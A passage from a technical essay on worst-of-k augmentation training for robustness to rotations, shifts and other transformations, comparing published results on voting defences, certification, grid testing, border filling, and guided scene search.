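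On all three datasets, models trained on the wider range gained more from voting. If the test rotates an image by 30 degrees, voting can rotate it by up to 45, which is far outside the range of a model trained only up to 30.

On CIFAR-10, voting added 8.2 points to worst-of-10 training with the usual 30-degree range, and the KL penalty added 6.3 points in Yang and colleagues' experiments. The two studies used different networks, and neither combined the methods. Since both methods mainly remove small failures, their combined gain may be smaller than the sum of their separate gains.

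### An attacker who knows about the vote

An attacker needs only one setting that causes an error to fool a single prediction, but to fool a vote would look for a setting where all the nearby settings cause errors too, by maximizing the average loss over many random votes. Rotations near the 30-degree limit are good candidates, since many of the votes then fall outside the range used in training. Engstrom and colleagues do not say whether their grid search attacked the vote itself or reused settings that had fooled the single prediction. If it reused those settings, 81.52% would be too optimistic.

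An attacker who can submit an image repeatedly could also keep trying until the random vote gives a wrong answer. If the vote fails 0.1% of the time at each of 775 settings, at least one failure occurs in 54% of searches. Fixing the random transformations in advance prevents this, but an attacker who learns them can then search the voting classifier like any other classifier.

*GSmooth* (2022) tests a related defence, which averages predictions over random transformations, against an attacker who follows the gradient of that average. On CIFAR-10 with rotations of up to 10 degrees, the defended network was 68.4% accurate under this attack, compared with 65.4% for an undefended network. The defence helped much more against Gaussian blur, raising accuracy from 3.4% to 68.1%. Gradient searches are weak for rotations, so a stronger attack could lower the 68.4% figure.

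*GSmooth* also proves, for 65.6% of the test images, that no rotation in the range changes the answer. Such proofs rely on overlap between the angles voted on before and after the attack. If the votes cover 15 degrees either way and an attacker turns the image by 10 degrees, two thirds of the angles stay the same. The correct label therefore keeps its majority if more than five sixths of the original angles gave that label. A turn of 30 degrees leaves no overlap, so this argument gives no guarantee for the voting scheme of Engstrom and colleagues over their full range.

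Even with overlap, the argument is only approximate for real images. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, point out that interpolation and rounding prevent two successive rotations from exactly matching a single larger one. A proof has to bound this error. *TSS* (2020) does so for rotation by checking a dense list of angles and calculating how much the pixels can change between neighbouring angles. For its votes, it adds random noise to the pixels instead of rotating the image further.

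For rotations of up to 30 degrees, *TSS* guarantees the correct answer on 63.6% of 500 CIFAR-10 test images, and its strongest attack left accuracy at 69.2%. The true worst-case accuracy lies between these figures. The computation can take as many as 5.6 million forward passes per image, with up to 10,000 noisy copies at each of 556 angles, although the program usually stops much earlier.

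## Choosing k and checking the trained model

On rotations and shifts, ten draws were much better than one, and twenty were only slightly better than ten. Other datasets and transformations may behave differently, so k has to be chosen separately for each project. The steps below are a reasonable way to choose it, although none of the studies discussed here tested them as a procedure.

1. Fix the range of each parameter by showing transformed images to people. Include the corners of the box, where every parameter is at its limit.
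2. Count the parameters. With three or fewer, lay out a test grid.
3. Estimate the classifier's failure fractions on held-out images, keeping a separate set for the final test.
4. Train with k = 1 and k = 10, changing nothing else. Several runs of each will show how much results vary by chance.
5. Measure grid accuracy on the held-out images and on a sample of the training images.
6. Try a larger k only if ten draws gave a clear gain and many training images still fail somewhere on the grid. Keep it only if the further gain repays the time.
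7. Test the chosen model once on the final test images, using a finer grid.

For the first step, Yang and colleagues derive the range from the poses that a dataset should cover. If objects can tilt up to 15 degrees left or right, the search must cover rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction, so that a photograph at one end can reach the other. Some photographs will then be tilted by 45 degrees, so people should check those as well.

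For the third step, random draws are better than the grid because the share of failing grid points gives too much weight to extreme shifts. On the 775-point grid, two of the five values for each shift are at the limits, so they account for 40% of the grid points, but only a quarter of the range is closer to a limit than to another grid value. With 500 random draws, an estimated failure fraction of 5% has a standard error of about one percentage point. If none of the draws fails, the failure fraction is probably below 0.6%.

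### An example with invented numbers

The figures in this example are invented. A factory sorts photographs of machine parts into 20 classes. Its camera can be up to 20 degrees off in either direction, and the lighting can multiply the brightness by 0.7 to 1.3. With 41 angles and seven brightness levels, the grid has 287 points. The factory sets aside 2,000 photographs for choosing k and another 2,000 for the final test.

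The model with k = 1 correctly labels 95% of the first 2,000 photographs when they are untransformed, but only 78% of the photographs are labeled correctly at all grid points. So 340 photographs are mislabeled only when transformed. Estimated from random draws, 240 of these fail at about 5% of settings and the other 100 at about 0.5%.

Suppose the training photographs have failing regions of the same sizes and each photograph comes up 100 times. One draw per visit would hit a larger region about five times on average and a smaller one less than once. Ten draws per visit would hit the larger region on about 40 visits and the smaller one on about five, so k = 10 is worth trying. The hours in the table assume that a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass.

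| k (invented example) | Training time | Grid accuracy, held-out images | Grid accuracy, training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 hours | 78% | 89% |
| 10 | 13 hours | 85% | 97% |
| 20 | 23 hours | 85.5% | 98% |

The first ten extra hours raise held-out accuracy by seven points, and the next ten raise it by half a point. With 2,000 photographs, each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so the half-point gain could be due to chance.

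The last column shows why the gain is so small. At k = 10, only 3% of the training photographs still fail anywhere on the grid, compared with 15% of the held-out ones. Most of the remaining failures are therefore on new photographs, which a longer search of the training photographs can do little to fix. The factory keeps k = 10 and uses the time saved to collect more photographs or try a consistency penalty. If 12% of the training photographs had still failed, a larger k would have been more likely to help.

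For the final test, the factory halves the grid spacing, which gives 81 angles and 13 brightness levels. It reports the accuracy on the second set of photographs, which is 84%.

### Testing with a stronger search

Testing a model with only the ten-draw search from training can make it look much more robust than it is. For example, Engstrom and colleagues' randomly augmented CIFAR-10 model scored about 80% under ten draws but 59% on the grid. The gap was larger for their MNIST model trained against small pixel changes, which scored 51.18% under ten draws and 1.20% on the grid.

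Testing with ten draws can also rank models in the wrong order. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary model scored slightly higher than the pixel-trained one under ten draws (20.13% against 19.38%) but lower on the grid (2.80% against 6.02%).

The grid can be too coarse. Yang and colleagues compared their usual 775-point grid with a 7,500-point grid, which reduced the spacing from 1.5 to 0.67 pixels for translation and from 2 to 0.8 degrees for rotation. Each cell of the table gives accuracy on the coarse grid, then on the fine one. All models used ten draws in training.

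| Dataset | Transformed images only | Mixed batches | Mixed batches, ALP penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 70.35% / 68.28% | 68.14% / 65.69% | 75.89% / 74.58% |
| SVHN | 89.75% / 89.29% | 88.83% / 88.02% | 92.17% / 91.79% |
| CIFAR-100 | 38.21% / 36.04% | 35.93% / 33.62% | 49.30% / 47.95% |

Without a penalty, accuracy fell by 2.1 to 2.5 points on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and by less than a point on SVHN. The three training methods kept the same order on every dataset, so the coarse grid is good enough for comparing models that are several points apart. It is less reliable for comparing k = 10 with k = 20, which differed by less than a point.

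If the 7,500-point grid uses ten equally spaced values from −3 to 3 pixels for each shift, it skips zero. The grid then leaves out the untransformed image and nearly all of the 775 coarse points, so an image can fail on the coarse grid and pass on the fine one. Halving the coarse grid's spacing avoids this problem. It gives nine values per shift and 61 angles, or 4,941 points that include all of the original 775, so accuracy can only stay the same or fall relative to the coarse grid.

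When halving the grid spacing, the tester can save work by skipping images that have already failed. If 7,000 of 10,000 images survive the coarse grid, checking them at the 4,166 new points takes about 29 million forward passes, nearly four times as many as the coarse test. If accuracy falls by more than the tester can accept, the tester needs to halve the spacing again. Finally, testing random transformations on the surviving images can find thin failing regions between the grid points.

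### Different border filling in training and use

Engstrom and colleagues usually filled the empty areas left by a rotation or shift with black, but also tried a mirror image of the area next to the edge. The table shows CIFAR-10 results for random augmentation with rotations of up to 30 degrees.

| Filling in training | Random accuracy, black | Random accuracy, mirrored | Grid accuracy, black | Grid accuracy, mirrored |
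|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 91.09% | 87.67% | 59.87% | 40.55% |
| Mirrored | 88.43% | 91.05% | 41.46% | 53.95% |
| Random choice of either | 90.98% | 91.28% | 56.95% | 52.60% |

Changing the filling from black to mirrored lowered the first model's grid accuracy by 19 points but its random accuracy by only 3. A large difference in grid accuracy between two fillings is the sign of this problem, which is easy to miss in a test on random transformations. Choosing the filling at random for each training image recovered most of the loss, though accuracy was 1 to 3 points lower than with training and testing on the same filling.

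When a camera tilts, the corners of the photograph show more of the scene, rather than black or mirrored pixels. If the original photographs are larger than the classifier's input, the program can rotate them before cropping, which fills the corners with real parts of the scene.

Black corners could also help a network infer how far an image has been rotated, a concern Yang and colleagues raised about their separate network for predicting the rotation and shift. In the more successful version of that experiment, grid accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 83.05% with black filling and 84.31% with mirrored filling. On SVHN the figures were 90.95% and 90.28%, so black corners gave no consistent advantage.

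### Settings that change or hide the label

If the transformation range is so wide that some settings change an image's correct label, training teaches the classifier wrong answers. Two signs of this are that people disagree with the labels near the limits of the range and that errors are concentrated between particular classes, such as 6 and 9 in handwritten digits.

A range can also be too wide for the network even if every label stays correct. Engstrom and colleagues trained ImageNet models on photographs with an added black border. Widening the random rotations from 30 to 40 degrees, and the shifts in proportion, lowered natural accuracy from 64.60% to 49.20% and grid accuracy on the original range from 28.51% to 22.10%. But on CIFAR-10 with the same kind of border, the wider range raised grid accuracy by 3 points.

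Training on the draw with the highest loss makes unreadable images more common. Suppose a tenth of the brightness range is too dark for anyone to recognize the object. With k = 1, a tenth of the training copies are unreadable. With k = 10, at least one of the ten draws is unreadable 65% of the time, and it will often have the highest loss because the classifier can only guess.

To check for this problem, the program can save the selected settings and copies for a few hundred images. If the settings cluster at one limit and people can't recognize the copies, the range is too wide. Another warning sign is natural accuracy that falls as k rises, as it did with AdvMix, the worst-of-5 method in the section on corruptions.

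Wrongly labelled photographs cause a different problem, because the copy with the highest loss is usually the one on which the classifier is most confident of the true class. Training on that copy pushes the classifier towards the wrong label. A larger k doesn't make these photographs more frequent, since each photograph contributes one copy per visit whatever the value of k. A photograph may be mislabelled if its selected copies are easy to recognize but keep a high loss throughout training. Correcting or removing such photographs is safer than changing k.

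### Lost robustness to pixel changes

Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2020) found in *Can we have it all?* that training networks on a wider range of random rotations made them less robust to small changes in individual pixels. Stronger training against pixel changes also made networks less robust to random rotations and shifts.

The table shows their CIFAR-10 results for VGG16. The rotations are random, up to 180 degrees in either direction. The pixel attack is a gradient search that can change each colour value by up to 8/255 of its range.

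| Training | Natural accuracy | Accuracy on random rotations | Accuracy under the pixel attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel attack only | 80.08% | 33.07% | 44.88% |
| Pixel attack on rotated images | 54.60% | 53.69% | 32.79% |
| Pixel attack, then rotations | 85.46% | 83.99% | 0.00% |
| Rotations, then pixel attack | 81.03% | 33.19% | 45.80% |
| Both, with gradually rising difficulty | 64.96% | 61.41% | 36.01% |

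A network trained against the pixel attack lost all its robustness to pixel changes when it was then trained on rotations. Anyone who fine-tunes a pixel-robust network with worst-of-k training should therefore measure pixel robustness before and after, because natural and grid accuracy would not show the loss.

The last row is the method that Kamath and colleagues recommend. It combines rotations with the pixel attack throughout training and increases the range of both each time the learning rate drops. It scored higher than ordinary combined training in all three columns, but its pixel robustness was 9 points lower and its natural accuracy 15 points lower than with training on the pixel attack alone.

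These results come from random augmentation and from rotations much wider than the usual 30 degrees, so they do not show how much worst-of-k training would reduce pixel robustness. Engstrom and colleagues tested the opposite direction and found that training against pixel changes lowered grid accuracy for rotations and shifts by 25 points on MNIST but raised it by 3 points on CIFAR-10.

Kamath and colleagues also prove a trade-off in a simplified statistical model, but this is weaker support than their experiments. They highlight a limit in which the classifier is almost perfectly robust to pixel changes while one key feature matches the label only half the time. This limit is impossible in their model, because accuracy under the pixel attack can't exceed the share of cases in which that feature matches the label.

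### Small finite sets: score every member

Random draws waste forward passes when the perturbation set has only a few members. Six draws with repetition from six equally likely options include four different ones on average, and they miss the worst option a third of the time. Scoring each option once takes the same six forward passes and always finds the worst one.

*MANTIS* (2026) takes this approach to train a detector of fake news. Before training, a language model rewrites each article in six ways:

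- in the style of mainstream news or of a tabloid;
- in neutral or more emotional language;
- as public information or as a piece meant to attract engagement.

The rewritings should keep the article's factual claims, so they also keep its label. At each training step, the program scores all six without storing gradients, then trains on the original article and the rewriting with the highest loss. The detector is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model with about 8 billion weights, and training adjusts only a small set of added weights.

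An ablation compared training on the highest-loss rewriting with training on a random one, which corresponds to k = 1. On GossipCop, a collection of entertainment news, the detector trained on random rewritings misclassified at least one of three rewritten versions for 8.95% of the articles it had classified correctly. Training on the highest-loss rewriting reduced this share to 5.06%. On PolitiFact, which contains political news, the share fell from 9.83% to 7.51%.

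The GossipCop test set has 1,584 articles, so the difference there is roughly 45 articles. The PolitiFact set has only 90, and the difference is about two articles, which could easily be chance. Both results are averages over three training runs, without error estimates.

*MANTIS* compares one random draw with an exhaustive search, a comparison that is missing for rotations, but it has no results for values of k in between. The exhaustive search is practical with six options. If a backward pass takes as long as a forward pass, which is plausible when most weights stay fixed, scoring all six makes a training step about 2.5 times as long as a step that uses the original and one random rewriting.

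A small set of rewritings still needs checking for any that change the correct label. Two annotators examined 60 rewritings and agreed, after discussing their differences, that 58 kept the factual claims. If one in 30 rewritings changes a claim and the errors are independent, 18% of articles have at least one bad rewriting among their six. Choosing the rewriting with the highest loss may favour the bad ones, for example when a rewriting removes the false claim from a story that is still labelled "fake".

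Robustness to six rewritings also does not guarantee robustness to others. The detector's accuracy was between 82% and 89% on four sets of articles rewritten in the styles of different publishers, compared with 93.7% on the original PolitiFact articles. Another detector was more accurate on two of the four sets.

### Many parameters: guide the search

Random draws become less effective as the number of parameters grows, especially if a failure depends on several of them at once. Nugent and Deng (2026) tested a guided search with 13 to 69 parameters in *Procedural Adversarial Learning*. They used programs that draw a complete scene from a list of numbers and also produce the correct answer, rather than altering photographs. The parameters control features such as lighting, layout, shape and pose.

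Their training method runs 16 searches side by side. Each search draws scenes from a Gaussian distribution and moves it towards the settings with the highest errors. A batch of 256 scenes is made up as follows:

1. Each of the 16 searches supplies 14 scenes, 224 in all.
2. The program draws the other 32 scenes uniformly at random.
3. The network's errors on the 224 scenes update the searches, and its losses on all 256 update the weights.
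4. Every 40 steps, the program restarts the four least useful searches, judged by how large their errors are and how far they are from the other searches.

Every scene the program scores also contributes to the weight update, so there is no separate selection pass. Nugent and Deng report that training is about as fast as with uniform random scenes.

Nugent and Deng do not test the worst of k draws for each image, because their tasks have no original photograph to transform. The closest method they test draws 256 random scenes and trains on the 13 with the highest loss, which is about as selective as taking the worst of 20. The table shows the largest error they could find for each trained network, averaged over five runs. The errors for the chair tasks are cross-entropy losses per pixel.

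| Task | Parameters | Uniform random training | Worst 13 of 256 random scenes | Guided search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of a surface | 25 | 43.4° | 38.4° | 16.0° |
| Finding chairs, simple scenes | 13 | 4.77 | 3.64 | 0.72 |
| Finding chairs, full scenes | 69 | 2.50 | 2.49 | 0.81 |
| Human pose | 49 | 569 mm | 547 mm | 320 mm |

Selecting among random scenes lowered the largest error by 0% to 24%, while the guided search lowered it by 44% to 85%. Every run of the guided search had a lower largest error than any run of the other methods. The comparison is slightly unfair to random selection, because each of its weight updates used only 13 scenes instead of 256. A softer version that used all 256 and gave more weight to high losses did a little better on three tasks, but still did much worse than the guided search.

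The guided search reduced typical accuracy. Compared with uniform training, it raised the median error from 0.9 to 1.7 degrees for surface direction and from 16 to 27 millimetres for pose.

Barbany Mayor's evolution strategy, by contrast, did no better than random draws for the same number of forward passes. One likely reason is that he ran a separate search for each image, with only a few evaluations each time the image came up in training. Nugent and Deng's searches range over all scenes together and get 224 new evaluations at every step, so they can follow the network's changing weaknesses.

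The same experiments show that a random test can miss much larger errors when there are this many parameters. For the uniformly trained surface network, the largest error in 65,536 random scenes was 5.5 degrees, compared with 43.4 degrees in the table. To find the larger errors, Nugent and Deng ran two kinds of search with a total of two million scenes per network. They then tried the worst scenes from each of 25 networks on all the others for the same task.

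Exchanging scenes this way can reveal a network's failures that a search run on that network alone misses. On the full chair scenes, it raised the average largest error found for the guided-search networks from 0.35 to 0.81. Anyone comparing several values of k can do the same with little extra work, by saving the settings that make one model fail and testing the other models on them.

Guided searches work best when a small change in a parameter causes a small change in the scene. In an early version of the simple chair task, moving or resizing an object also changed its colour, apparently at random. The networks' own searches in that version found an average largest error of only 0.17, while scenes from other networks raised it to 1.66. After Nugent and Deng made colour depend on fewer parameters, the figures were 0.64 and 0.72.

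Random scenes are worth adding to the test even when it includes a guided search. When Nugent and Deng tested SAM 3, a large general-purpose image model, on the simple chair scenes, a guided search of up to one million scenes found a largest error of 2.98, but one of the 65,536 random scenes had an error of 3.29.
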